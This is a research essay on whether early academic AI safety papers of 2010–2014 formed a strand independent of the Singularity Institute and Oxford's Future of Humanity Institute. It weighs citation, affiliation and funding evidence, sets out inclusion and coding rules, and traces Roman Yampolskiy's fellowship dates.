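# Did early academic AI safety form a separate strand? The evidence of citations and affiliations, 2010–2014

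## The question, the two institutes and the papers

AI safety is the field of research on keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Most of its literature is recent, but a few papers on controlling machines more intelligent than people appeared in academic journals and conference proceedings between 2010 and 2014. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wrote or co-wrote several of them. Others came from the philosopher David Chalmers, a group at Oxford, and researchers working on mathematical models of ideal agents.

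Writers on the field's history disagree about where these papers came from. Some say academic work on the problem arose independently in computer science and philosophy. Others say it grew out of two organisations that had worked on the problem for years: the Singularity Institute, a Californian nonprofit, and the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford (together, "the two institutes"). The central question is whether the papers form a separate strand, meaning a body of work whose authors, sources and readers are largely distinct from those of the two institutes.

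### What turns on the answer

Agreement among several people is evidence that a worry has some merit if they reached it without talking to each other or reading the same things, but it adds little if they all got the worry from one person.

An example with made-up numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a careful author is twice as likely to publish a warning about advanced AI if the danger is real as if it is not, and a reader starts at odds of 1 to 4 that the danger is real. One warning doubles the odds to 2 to 4, or one chance in three. Three warnings from independent authors multiply the odds by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, which gives 8 to 4, or two chances in three. But if two of the three authors were only repeating the other one, the odds only double, and the reader should stay at one chance in three. Multiplying is valid only if one author's warning makes another's no more likely,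 both in the case where the danger is real and in the case where it is not.

Most cases fall somewhere in between. An author who hears an argument from a friend and then checks it carefully adds something, and authors who never met can still share a source. The statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" of self-improving machines in the 1960s, and Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of machines coming to dominate people. Anyone writing in 2011 could have started from either, so even complete separation from the two institutes would not amount to full independence.

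The evidence of citations and affiliations bears on how much the number of people making these arguments should count, but not on whether the arguments are sound, which a reader can judge by reading them. Ahmed and colleagues, who are critics of the field, make a similar connection in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, where they hold that one has to understand the community behind AI safety to evaluate its claims.

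### Who has claimed descent, and who independence

Most published histories suggest that early academic AI safety grew out of an existing strand rather than forming a separate one. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) treat nearly everything before 2000 as speculation and begin the formal work with Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Singularity Institute, and Nick Bostrom, founder of the Future of Humanity Institute. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) write that the AI safety paradigm "originates with philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky". Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* describes the early work as "closely tied to transhumanism", the movement to overcome human biological limits with technology, and dates AI safety's separation from that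 movement to after 2013.

Outsiders and critics give much the same account. Ahmed and colleagues call three sets of ideas "foundational" to the field: effective altruism (a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good), longtermism (the view that the far future matters a great deal morally) and the study of existential risk. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia.

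I would not count these as five confirmations, because few of them are based on an examination of the papers. Burden and colleagues say at the outset that they will "primarily discuss" two researchers of that era, so Yampolskiy is missing from that part of their text because of the subject they chose. Burden was also a postdoctoral researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which has close ties to the community whose history he was writing. Roytburg and Miller's statement comes from a background sketch, and their data begin in 2020. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history posted on the forum LessWrong, does use data, a table of 323 dated events, and it calls the Future of Humanity Institute "the institute where it all began". But all five events it records for 2005–2012 are foundings of organisations rather than papers, so the table inevitably shows a field that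 began with institutes. It also dates the founding of the Singularity Institute to 2005, five years late. It warns that its counts reflect how densely the events were collected, not how much work was done.

The independence account has fewer open advocates and mostly appears in histories that start somewhere else. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces AI safety and AI ethics to the ethics of technology, science and technology studies, and safety engineering, which studies accidents in complex systems. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) describes the field as growing from AI's long-standing contacts with other disciplines, and names Bostrom and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell as recent high-profile endorsers. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2017) credits Yampolskiy with proposing the concept of AI safety engineering. These histories are still compatible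 with descent, because an author can take methods from safety engineering and the problem itself from the Singularity Institute.

Yampolskiy's own claim in print is narrower. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) state that he coined the phrase "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering", with "AI Safety" as its short form, in 2010, and that he presented the ideas at a peer-reviewed conference in 2011. They acknowledge in a footnote that "Safe AI" had appeared in a journal article's title in 1995. The Lifeboat Foundation (2025), which gave him an award, repeats the claim to the term and calls him a founding researcher. The claim concerns the name and does not extend to having worked apart from the institutes. The 2016 paper also gives some evidence against such a separation, since it lists "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term, as one of the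 usual names for the subject before 2010.

The later success of the name "AI Safety" does not help much to answer the question either. The Singularity Institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had adopted the name by August 2014 (MIRI, 2014). Yampolskiy and Spellchecker list eleven web pages as evidence that the field had accepted the name. By my count, six of these belong to MIRI, LessWrong and related organisations such as 80,000 Hours and the Future of Life Institute.

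Yampolskiy also recalls the early years in UofL News' *Q&A*, an interview with his university's news service, where he says that there was "no funding, no journals and no conferences" for the subject. The isolation this suggests fits both accounts, since a researcher without colleagues in his own discipline may either work alone or look for company outside it. In the period itself, he came closest to addressing the question at the end of *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (2012), where he writes that "a few devoted enthusiasts" had long made such work public on forums, blogs and personal websites, and that "the time has come for the singularity research to join mainstream science". This describes work moving from an online circle into the universities, which is nearer to descent than to independence.

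A third view comes from inside the Singularity Institute. Muehlhauser (2012), then its executive director, compiled a timeline of ideas about AI risk that goes back to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863. He concluded that the ideas did not come from "a Few Great Men" but developed gradually as they "passed from mind to mind" over many decades. If he is right, "independent or descended?" is partly a bad question, and it is better to ask how much each paper took from whom.

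### The two institutes

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. Burden and colleagues describe its original mission as building safe advanced AI itself. It later turned to the dangers such a system would pose, though they could not date the change. Two of Yudkowsky's early ideas recur in the academic papers. "Friendly AI" means a system whose actions on the whole benefit humanity. "Coherent extrapolated volition" is his proposal that such a system should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Much of the institute's writing appeared on its own website and on LessWrong, the discussion forum Yudkowsky started in 2009. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an overview by the charity evaluator GiveWell, notes that the institute's research involved more mathematics, formal logic and formal philosophy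 than most work in machine learning.

The institute changed its name, so it can appear under two names in the affiliation lines of 2010–2014, and a program that matches names will count it twice. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) recounts that Singularity University, a separate organisation started by Ray Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, acquired the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and the "Singularity" brand, and that the institute became MIRI. Burden and colleagues date the renaming to 2012, but the institute announced its new name in January 2013. MIRI's website also uses the new name for earlier events. MIRI (2011), an interview dated September 2011, introduces Muehlhauser as a "New MIRI Research Fellow" more than a year before the new name was announced.

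Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and it closed in April 2024. It studied AI among other large questions about humanity's prospects. Because the institute was part of a university and its staff published in ordinary academic journals, its papers look more conventional than the Singularity Institute's. Bostrom's best-known contributions on AI are the orthogonality thesis (almost any level of intelligence can go with any goal) and the idea of instrumental convergence (agents with very different goals will tend to want the same means, such as resources and their own survival). After his book *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014, nearly everyone writing on the subject had the same book to cite, and a separate strand would have been much harder to detect.

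Both institutes were small. GiveWell put the annual budget of each at about $1 million in 2015, and Timelines Wiki names Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as key funders of the early field. GiveWell also found that mainstream computer scientists had paid the subject limited attention before an open letter of January 2015, so anyone who took an interest in 2011 had few other places to pursue it.

Both institutes had ties to people who worked or studied elsewhere. Besides employing research fellows, the Singularity Institute hosted visiting fellows for limited periods, appointed research associates who kept their jobs or studies, and listed outside advisors. The Future of Humanity Institute had research associates with posts at other universities, including the economist Robin Hanson of George Mason University. These looser ties are difficult to classify. One example is Yampolskiy, whom MIRI has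 described as "a past visiting fellow".

People at the two institutes also wrote together. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote a handbook chapter on the ethics of AI, and the Future of Humanity Institute reported on its site that Muehlhauser had co-written a paper with Bostrom on the dangers of AI. These collaborations are a reason to treat the institutes as one group when asking whether anyone else formed a separate strand, although their publication habits were quite different.

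### The papers

The argument over a separate strand concerns a short list of works.

- Chalmers's "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010. Chalmers, known mainly for his work on consciousness, sets out the case for an intelligence explosion as a formal argument and discusses how people might limit the risks.
- Yampolskiy (2013), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*, argues against trying to build machines that make moral judgements and for building machines that are safe by design. He gave the paper in October 2011 in Thessaloniki, at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI.
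- *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* is his other Thessaloniki paper. It surveys dozens of proposals for dealing with superintelligent machines and sorts them into five groups, from banning development to building in the right motives.
- Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the singularity*, in a 2012 issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, takes up a problem that Chalmers had posed about confining an AI system and tries to state it formally.
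- Yampolskiy and Fox (2012), in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, propose a science of safety engineering for intelligent agents as an alternative to machine ethics. Joshua Fox's printed affiliation is the Singularity Institute.
- Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, all of the Future of Humanity Institute, published "Thinking Inside the Box" in *Minds and Machines* in 2012. They assess the idea of an AI system that only answers questions.
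- Kaj Sotala and Yampolskiy's "Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk" is a long survey of what people had proposed to do about the risk from artificial general intelligence, that is, AI with abilities as broad as a person's. MIRI issued it as a report in 2013, and the journal version went online in December 2014.
- A more mathematical group of papers comes from conferences and a journal on artificial general intelligence. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring (2011) analyse idealised agents that can rewrite their own code or tamper with their own inputs. Bill Hibbard (2012) defines an agent's goals over its learned model of the world, so that it gains nothing by deceiving its own sensors. Daniel Dewey (2011) argues that agents which maximise a reward signal will not reliably do what their designers want, and describes agents that learn what to value instead.

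The rules for including and dating papers have to be set before anyone starts counting, because a difference of a year or two can reverse the answer to who could have read whom. The two Thessaloniki papers appear next to each other in one Springer volume, and both go back to talks given in 2011, but one carries a 2012 copyright line and a bibliographic database dates the other to 2013. *Leakproofing the singularity* has a 2011 copyright line in a 2012 issue.

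### Affiliations, acknowledgements and citations as evidence

An affiliation line, printed under an author's name, shows the employer or organisation the author chose to list, usually around the time of submission. It is not a reliable record of fellowships, advisory roles or grants. *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* lists only Louisville, where Yampolskiy worked, so it doesn't show whether he had other ties. Editors also tend to take these lines on trust. The co-author of Yampolskiy's 2016 paper is listed as "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft Corporation, evidently a joke about the spelling checker in Word. A program that took this line literally would record a collaboration between Louisville and industry.

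A tie to an institute also doesn't prove agreement with it. In an interview for MIRI, Yampolskiy told Muehlhauser that the steps towards Friendly AI were "simply impossible" and that fully autonomous machines should never be built. Muehlhauser granted that Friendly AI might be impossible but defended the attempt. Yet in the abstract of their joint paper, Yampolskiy and Fox call on scientists to develop systems with human-friendly values "that they provably retain", which is very close to the Singularity Institute's programme. Fox may have written that sentence, or Yampolskiy may have changed his mind, but we can't tell from the names on the paper.

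Acknowledgements come closer to showing how a paper was made, because authors use them to thank people for comments, invitations and money. Thanks to somebody at an institute are good evidence of contact before publication, but weak evidence of influence, since people thank critics as well as teachers. A missing acknowledgement is even weaker evidence, because some authors never write them and editors sometimes cut them for space.

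A citation shows that an author knew of a work, or at least of its existence, by the time the paper went to press. It does not show when the author came across the work or what role it played in the argument. The cited work may be the source of the whole problem, a view under attack, or something added because a referee asked for it. Hibbard plainly knew the Singularity Institute's work well before 2010, since he published critiques of its ideas in 2003 and 2005. Counting his references to the institute as a sign of loyalty would mistake a critic for a supporter. Omissions are also ambiguous, because much of the institute's output was online, and an academic author might learn from a blog post but cite a respectable journal article on the same point.

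For similar reasons, Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship rather than citations to study the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. They argue that citation data are noisy, run in one direction and reflect intellectual reception imperfectly, whereas people who write a paper together have certainly worked together. The separation they found depended on whether they linked people or papers. In their co-authorship network, 83.1% of ties joined authors in the same camp. When they linked papers through shared authors instead, the figure fell to 71.2%, because a few bridging papers make a literature look more integrated than the people who write it.

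Their preference for co-authorship is hard to apply to 2010–2014. They had 20,690 authors, and still had 4,564 after dropping everyone with a single paper. The same rule would remove several of the authors listed above and leave a network too small for percentages to mean much. With so few papers, the analysis has to rely partly on citations despite the noise, and someone has to read them as well as count them.

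A single dated fellowship or line of thanks can establish a link between an author and an institute, but the absence of acknowledgements cannot rule one out, because people talk at conferences and read things they never cite. If a search finds no links, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find any that existed.

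## Choosing the papers and stating the tests in advance

The choice of papers affects how likely a search is to find links. This report has introduced eleven papers so far, counting Orseau and Ring's two papers of 2011 separately, and at least three of them (27%) have an author from one of the two institutes. Adding three items by institute staff that Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, cite from the institutes' own websites would raise the share to six in fourteen (43%): a report by Armstrong, a survey on machine intelligence by Sandberg and Bostrom, and a paper by Yudkowsky on the complexity of human values. Adding eight works on machine ethics (the study of how to build machines that make acceptable moral choices) from the same reference list instead would lower it to three in nineteen (16%).

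### Searching an index by keyword

Most bibliometric studies build their sample by searching an index of publications for a phrase. Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, searched the titles, abstracts and keywords in Scopus, a large commercial index, for "AI safety" or "safe AI". They ended up with 608 documents dated from 1995 to June 2025. None of these are from 2010, eight are from 2011–2014, and 81.6% are from 2021 or later.

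We can learn very little about the early years from the averages in such a sample. Eight documents are 1.3% of the total, so even if MIRI staff had written all of them, that would have added only 1.3 percentage points to MIRI's share. The average of 3.55 authors per paper almost entirely reflects papers from the 2020s. Azmi and colleagues also left authors with only one paper off their co-authorship map. Like the cut Roytburg and Miller made, this suits a large field better than a small one.

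Their ranking of institutions puts the University of Louisville and the University of Oxford in joint first place, with 25 papers each. But Yampolskiy alone has 25 papers in the sample, exactly Louisville's total, so the tie is not evidence of an independent centre in Kentucky as productive as Bostrom's university. The ranking lists Louisville's engineering school, with 16 papers, as a separate institution. A search for "AI safety" also favours Yampolskiy, who claims the phrase as his own, over people who wrote about "Friendly AI".

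The same search can find one of an author's papers and miss another. Hibbard published two papers side by side in the proceedings of a 2012 conference on artificial general intelligence. "Decision support for safe AI design" matches on its title, but "Avoiding unintended AI behaviors" would need a match in its abstract or keywords. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, perhaps the fullest guide to the early literature, has neither phrase in its title, abstract or printed keywords, so the search misses it unless Scopus staff added a suitable keyword.

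Other search phrases bias the sample in the opposite direction. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) searched the open index OpenAlex for "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" and got 3,437 results. Bostrom introduced "existential risk" in 2002, so a search for it favours authors who had read him or someone he influenced. This sample, too, has few documents from the early years. After filtering, it has only about 10 for 2010, covering every kind of catastrophe, compared with more than 150 for 2023.

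Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched more widely. They wrote separate queries for topics such as explainability, value alignment and AI policy, and ran them in Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar on papers from 1985 to 2019. They adjusted the queries in Scopus until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant, a share they call purity. Purity doesn't measure how many relevant papers a search misses. If 30 relevant papers exist and a search returns ten, nine of them relevant, its purity is 90% although it has missed 21 papers. Such omissions may be tolerable in a map of a field with thousands of papers, but in a short historical list they could remove one side of the comparison.

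The data from Juric and colleagues have further problems here. They found a large increase in research since 2015, driven mainly by work on making AI systems interpretable, and the journal with the most technical papers in their sample is *Expert Systems with Applications*, with 249. That is a different literature from the one in dispute. They also combined "machine ethics", "friendly AI" and "existential risk" with "AI" in a single query for AI ethics, so its count can't show whether people who wrote about Friendly AI were separate from people who wrote about machine ethics. Juric and colleagues acknowledge that much of the interesting work appeared only on preprint servers and blogs and in blog comments, which matters a good deal for an institute that published on its own website.

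### Following references from a seed paper

A researcher can instead start from one paper, collect the works it cites and the later works that cite it, and repeat the process with each new paper. This finds relevant work whatever its authors called the subject. Chalmers's 2010 article, for instance, leads forward to *Leakproofing the singularity* and to commentaries in the same journal by Daniel Dennett, Robin Hanson, Marcus Hutter and others. A search from that article could easily miss the formal work on idealised agents if that work cited mathematics and not philosophy.

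This method partly assumes the answer, because it can only find papers that citations connect to the starting point. If a separate strand existed and the researcher started from an institute paper, the search would miss that strand, and the papers it did find would look like one well-connected field.

Jehn and colleagues' clean-up has a similar effect. They discarded documents that shared no references with the main group, as well as clusters of five or fewer documents. This was reasonable, since "existential risk" also appears in papers on unrelated subjects, such as a patient's illness. They also checked the unconnected documents by hand and brought a few back into the discussion. Without that check, the same filter applied to 2010–2014 would delete the papers that best supported the claim of a separate strand.

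Using several seed papers reduces the problem. One could start from Chalmers, from Orseau and Ring, from one of Yampolskiy's Thessaloniki papers and from "Thinking Inside the Box", and count the steps before their citation trails meet. Meeting only at I. J. Good's 1965 article would be much weaker evidence of a common origin than meeting at a Singularity Institute report.

### Taking the list from a published survey

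Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey has more than 300 references. They include all three kinds of work that the other methods tend to miss: machine ethics; the formal papers by Dewey, Hibbard, Orseau and Ring; and reports and posts from the institutes and LessWrong. They also include a lot of background material, such as papers on cochlear implants, computer worms and the treatment of psychopathy, so someone still has to sort the list by subject.

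The dates need checking as well. The survey dates Yudkowsky's chapter "Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk" to 2011, but its second reference dates the book containing that chapter to 2008. Using the 2011 date would wrongly include one of the Singularity Institute's best-known texts in the period.

The survey is not neutral either. An earlier version, Sotala, Yampolskiy and Muehlhauser's *[draft] Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, lists the Singularity Institute's executive director as third author. The published version thanks him for "extensive assistance" and thanks Hibbard, Dewey, Armstrong, Sandberg and Fox, all of whom wrote papers that belong on the list, for their comments. I would expect such a survey to be very good at finding work known to the institutes' circle and worse at finding work by people nobody there had met. However, it also cites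 Hibbard's critique of the Singularity Institute and a long sceptical post about the institute by Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell.

A different survey would give a very different list. In their account of the period up to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Burden and colleagues cite only two works from 2010–2014. Bostrom wrote both, so the two institutes account for the whole list. Using the lists that organisations keep of their own papers can also shift a sample towards the institutes. The forum post *What holds AI safety together?* mapped co-authorship in 200 papers, and a commenter suspected that adding the organisations' lists would bring the total to between 400 and 500.

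### The inclusion rules and a comparison group

Since these methods fail in different ways, the safest course is to use all of them, pool the results, and then apply the same rules to every paper found. The resulting fixed list is the corpus. I would use these rules:

- The first public version, whether a talk, a preprint or a printed article, dates from 2010 to 2014.
- The paper appeared in a journal, in conference proceedings or in an edited academic book by the end of 2015.
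- Its main subject is how to prevent harm from AI with human-level or greater abilities.
- Reports and posts that the institutes only published themselves stay out of the corpus, but they count as sources that a corpus paper can cite.
- Papers with an author from either institute stay in, and every result appears both with and without them.

The last rule matters most because leaving out institute papers from the start would make the remaining papers look more separate than the literature was. Reporting only the full total would mostly show that institute staff had institute affiliations.

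Even a well-chosen corpus needs a comparison group. Suppose its papers share an average of six references with papers from the two institutes. Any two papers on intelligent machines from around 2012 might share that many, since many authors cited Alan Turing, Isaac Asimov and Good. An average of six would be strong evidence of common sources if machine ethics papers from the same years shared only one reference with the institutes' papers, but unremarkable if they shared five.

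Machine ethics suits this purpose because its authors also wrote about controlling the behaviour of machines, often in the same journals, but had their own conferences and founding texts. Some papers match closely. For example, *Topoi* published Yampolskiy and Fox's paper on safety engineering and Paul Bello and Selmer Bringsjord's paper on how to build a moral machine with consecutive article numbers. Matching papers by journal and year also removes some differences in house style, such as how many references an editor allows.

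The comparison papers should be every eligible paper from a few journals and proceedings, not those in Sotala and Yampolskiy's reference list, which are the machine ethics papers that writers on AI risk already knew. Some papers could fit either group, such as Muehlhauser and Louie Helm's chapter "The singularity and machine ethics". A simple rule is to place each paper by its main subject, then repeat the analysis without the doubtful ones to see whether the result changes.

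The other comparison is with the institutes' own papers. If a corpus paper resembles them as closely as they resemble each other, it looks like part of the same body of work.

### Three hypotheses and what they predict

"Separate" and "descended" leave out an obvious third possibility, that people with training from elsewhere took up a problem the institutes had posed. The three hypotheses are then:

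- **Separate strand:** the authors came to the problem without the institutes, used other sources and wrote mainly for other readers.
- **Branch:** the papers extended the institutes' work into academic journals, through people who already belonged to their circle.
- **Bridge:** the authors brought outside expertise, for example in computer security or philosophy, to a problem they took largely from the institutes.

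| Evidence | Separate strand | Branch | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation dates | No ties before an author's first paper on the subject; any ties come afterwards | Posts or fellowships before the first paper | Main job elsewhere; visits, fellowships or small grants before or around the first paper |
| Co-authors | Almost all from outside the institutes | Mostly institute staff and fellows | From both sides, with a few people supplying most of the links |
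| Shared references | About as few in common with institute papers as the comparison group has | Nearly as many as institute papers share with each other | Institute works for the problem, outside works for the methods |
| Later citers | Mostly authors without ties, in mainstream venues | Mostly the institutes and their associates | Substantial numbers in both groups |

A mainstream venue here means a journal or conference that neither institute ran, edited or sponsored.

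The order of events matters in the first row. An invitation from the Singularity Institute would count against an author's independence if it came before the paper was published, but an author invited only afterward may have worked independently until then.

Almost any mixed result seems to fit the bridge hypothesis, so it needs a condition under which it fails. One could require, for instance, that at least a quarter of the later citations come from each side, and that corpus papers share clearly more references with institute papers than machine ethics papers do. A quarter is an arbitrary figure, but choosing it beforehand prevents anyone from adjusting it later to get the answer they prefer.

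It is also quite possible that no single hypothesis fits the whole corpus. For example, the mathematical papers might be a separate strand while Yampolskiy's are a bridge. Anyone testing such groups should name them before looking at the results, because almost any collection of papers will contain a subgroup that looks unusual.

### Fixing the coding rules before counting

Deciding who counts as affiliated requires judgment. The journal version of the survey lists Sotala's affiliation as MIRI, but an earlier LessWrong notice of its release, also titled *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, calls him a "past" MIRI researcher. Both may be accurate in some sense. A researcher who chooses between them after seeing the other results can classify the paper to suit a preferred conclusion.

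A few such choices allow many versions of the same count. Suppose there are three thresholds for a tie (only paid posts; posts, fellowships and grants; or any tie, including advisory roles), two ways to date a paper (first talk or final publication), two ways to treat undated ties, and two ways to treat joint papers (one affiliated author is enough, or most must be affiliated). That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 versions. Without any dishonesty, a researcher could try several and settle on the one that seemed most sensible, which will often be the one that agrees with what they already believed.

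I would grade ties by strength instead of answering yes or no, and count a tie only if it began before the first public version of the paper. Undated ties would go in a separate column. Two people should code the authors independently, without having seen the citation results, and report how often they disagreed. I would also publish all 24 versions of the analysis, because if 22 of them support the same conclusion, the choice of rules hardly matters.

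### What a corpus of 20 to 40 papers allows

With so few papers, the tests can detect only large differences. If 15 of 30 papers had a prior tie to an institute, the 95% confidence interval for that 50% share would run from about 33% to 67%. At the same share, the interval would run from 30% to 70% with 20 papers and from 35% to 65% with 40, so doubling the corpus would narrow it by only about a quarter.

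Comparing groups is no easier. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the papers were assigned to the two groups at random. Suppose 12 of 20 corpus papers (60%) cite an institute's work, against 6 of 20 machine ethics papers (30%). Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 11% of the time. With 14 against 6, the figure falls to about 2.6%. With 40 papers in each group, it would be roughly 1% for 60% against 30%.

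The corpus is meant to contain every paper, not a sample, so plain descriptions of it have no margin of error apart from coding mistakes. If 15 of the 30 papers have ties, then half of them do. But these calculations still apply to the hypotheses, which are about why the ties formed the pattern they did. In so small a literature, one conference invitation or one helpful referee could have changed several entries.

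The papers also aren't independent of each other, which I think is a more serious limitation than their number. Yampolskiy wrote or co-wrote five of the eleven introduced so far, and grouping papers that share an author reduces the eleven to six groups. A standard correction divides the number of papers by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of papers per group and *r* is how strongly papers in the same group resemble each other, from 0 to 1. Thirty papers in groups of three, with *r* at 0.5, carry about as much information as 30 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 15 independent ones. The interval around 50% then runs from about 27% to 73%.

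If a search found no ties in any of 30 independent papers, the true rate could still be as high as 9.5% at the usual 95% confidence level, assuming the search would have caught every tie. If it catches only half of them, the upper limit doubles to about 19%.

If four independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. One striking result among the four should therefore not settle the question, unless it came from the test that the researcher named beforehand as the most important.

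These limits rule out elaborate statistical models and automatic clustering, but some useful checks remain. The simplest is to remove each author's papers in turn and repeat every count. If the corpus appears to be a separate strand only with Yampolskiy's papers included, or only with them removed, the result mostly reflects his career and is weak evidence about the literature as a whole.

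## Tracing affiliations, acknowledgements and funding

Because Yampolskiy wrote or co-wrote five of the eleven papers introduced so far, a mistake about his ties to the institutes would distort the results more than a mistake about anyone else's. The dates of those ties are also among the hardest to establish, because the records conflict.

### Where to look and how to grade a link

The search starts with the paper and works outwards:

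1. Read the affiliation line in every version of the paper, including conference drafts and reprints.
2. Read the acknowledgements, and find out where each person thanked was working at the time.
3. Read the author's CVs and profile pages, from several different years if possible.
4. Check the institutes' staff pages, advisor pages and newsletters, in archived copies where these exist.
5. Check the programmes of events that the institutes ran or hosted.
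6. Look for grants, prizes and scholarships.

Each link then gets a date and one of five grades: employment, fellowship, advisory role, event (such as an invited talk or a prize) or thanks. The grade should depend on what a position involved, because titles can mislead. MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* announced that the institute had hired Sotala as a full-time research fellow, which was an ordinary job despite its title. Research associates had a much looser tie. According to a reply in *the singularity institute is expanding its research program*, a LessWrong discussion, they did not get enough support to do research full time, and the programme added research "with almost no increase in our funding levels".

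*Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, a notice from 2009–10 signed "Anna", offered visiting fellows at the Singularity Institute room, board and, if necessary, airfare, but no stipend. Applicants could begin with a quick email. By contrast, the Future of Humanity Institute's three-year research fellowship on machine superintelligence paid £29,099 to £39,107 a year, according to an advertisement that Sandberg (2012) forwarded to a mailing list. This report counts that post as employment, and counts both visiting fellows and research associates under fellowship.

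Many links have no recorded start date, but knowing the latest date they could have begun can still help. If a 2013 page lists someone as a past fellow, the fellowship must have begun before a 2014 paper, though not necessarily before a 2011 one.

Old web pages need checking against archived copies. The September and November 2012 newsletters on MIRI's website use its later name, so somebody evidently edited them afterwards and may have changed other details too. Yampolskiy's profile on The Conversation repeats his university biography almost word for word, so the two count as one source. Databases of positions are useful for finding leads but don't always give dates. AI Watch's summary table, for example, lists Bostrom under seven organisations, including both institutes, without dates.

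Similar names can also produce false links. In 2012 Yampolskiy received a $24,000 scholarship from Singularity University, which is not the Singularity Institute. Fox gave a paper in October 2011 at a "Future of Humanity Conference" in Jerusalem, but the title alone does not show that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was involved.

Even a careful search will miss many ties. In a comment on *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, another LessWrong discussion, someone with evident inside knowledge described "thousands upon thousands of hours of dialogue" between researchers at the two institutes and others. Almost none of that work had reached print. Suppose half of all authors had a tie before their first paper, and a search finds half of those ties. Out of 100 authors, it would find ties for 25 and none for the other 75, though 25 of those 75 would have one. Finding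 nothing would then lower the chance of a tie only from one half to one third.

### Yampolskiy before and after October 2011

Yampolskiy's papers show no sign of a tie of his own. *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* has no acknowledgements or funding note between its conclusion and reference list. The library record of *Leakproofing the singularity* lists only the University of Louisville as his affiliation, as does his byline in the paper with Fox.

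His profiles are more informative. He writes in the Future of Life Institute's *Roman Yampolskiy*, a page of his answers to questions, that he was a fellow of MIRI in 2010 and a research advisor in 2012. The biography that Muehlhauser published with his 2013 interview describes him as a past visiting fellow but gives no year. But the honours list on his page at bepress, a host for academic profiles, includes only one visiting fellowship, held in 2015 jointly at MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley organisation that teaches reasoning skills. The University of Louisville's *Roman V. Yampolskiy, Ph.D* lists both the fellowship and the advisory role without dates.

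Two stays would most simply reconcile these records. A biography from 2013 can't refer to a visit in 2015. The 2015 entry also doesn't look like a misdated visit from 2010, because the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* shows that CFAR only became a separate organisation around the end of 2012. The honours list has no entries before 2011, so it would omit a 2010 fellowship even if one took place.

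The missing MIRI advisory role is harder to explain, since the same list includes a research advisor role at a Danish centre in 2016. Perhaps he did not consider the MIRI role an honour, or the year is wrong.

The known history of the visiting fellows programme makes 2010 plausible. The institute was still accepting applications in March of that year, both for the summer and in general. Muehlhauser reported in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* that Jasen Murray, who ran the programme, resigned at the end of summer 2011.

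However, Yampolskiy's dates are not reliable to the year. His Future of Life Institute profile dates his post at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute to 2018 and his Foresight Institute fellowship to 2019, while his honours list gives 2015 and 2018. The profile has the later date in both cases, and he may have given the first year of a position in one place and a later year in the other. If the profile's date for MIRI is also late, he visited before 2010, and the visit still came before his papers. Two examples are too few to assume that it is, though.

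Yampolskiy may instead have visited the Singularity Institute in Berkeley in 2012, when he attended Singularity University's programme and won a prize in its app competition at NASA Ames in California. That would make him a "past visiting fellow" by 2013, but it would put the visit after both of his Thessaloniki talks. The date he gives for the visit counts against this explanation, and there is no clear sign that the visiting fellows programme continued after Murray left. So 2010 seems more likely, but an archived list of the 2010 fellows or a CV from 2011 would be much better evidence than any of the later profiles.

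| Date | Event | How firm the date is |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Joins the University of Louisville | Firm |
| 2010 | Visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute | His own later statement; the institute confirms a visit by 2013, but not the year |
| October 2011 | Gives two papers in Thessaloniki | Firm |
| 2012 | Attends Singularity University | Firm, but not a tie to either institute |
| 2012 | Research advisor to the Singularity Institute | His own later statement; his university page confirms the role, but not the year |
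| 2012 | *Leakproofing the singularity* and the paper with Fox appear | Firm to the year |
| 2013 | MIRI issues the survey with Sotala and interviews him | Firm |
| 2015 | Visiting fellow at MIRI and CFAR | His own honours list |

If the 2010 date is right, the fellowship began between nine and 21 months before the Thessaloniki talks. That timing would contradict the separate-strand prediction and match the bridge prediction.

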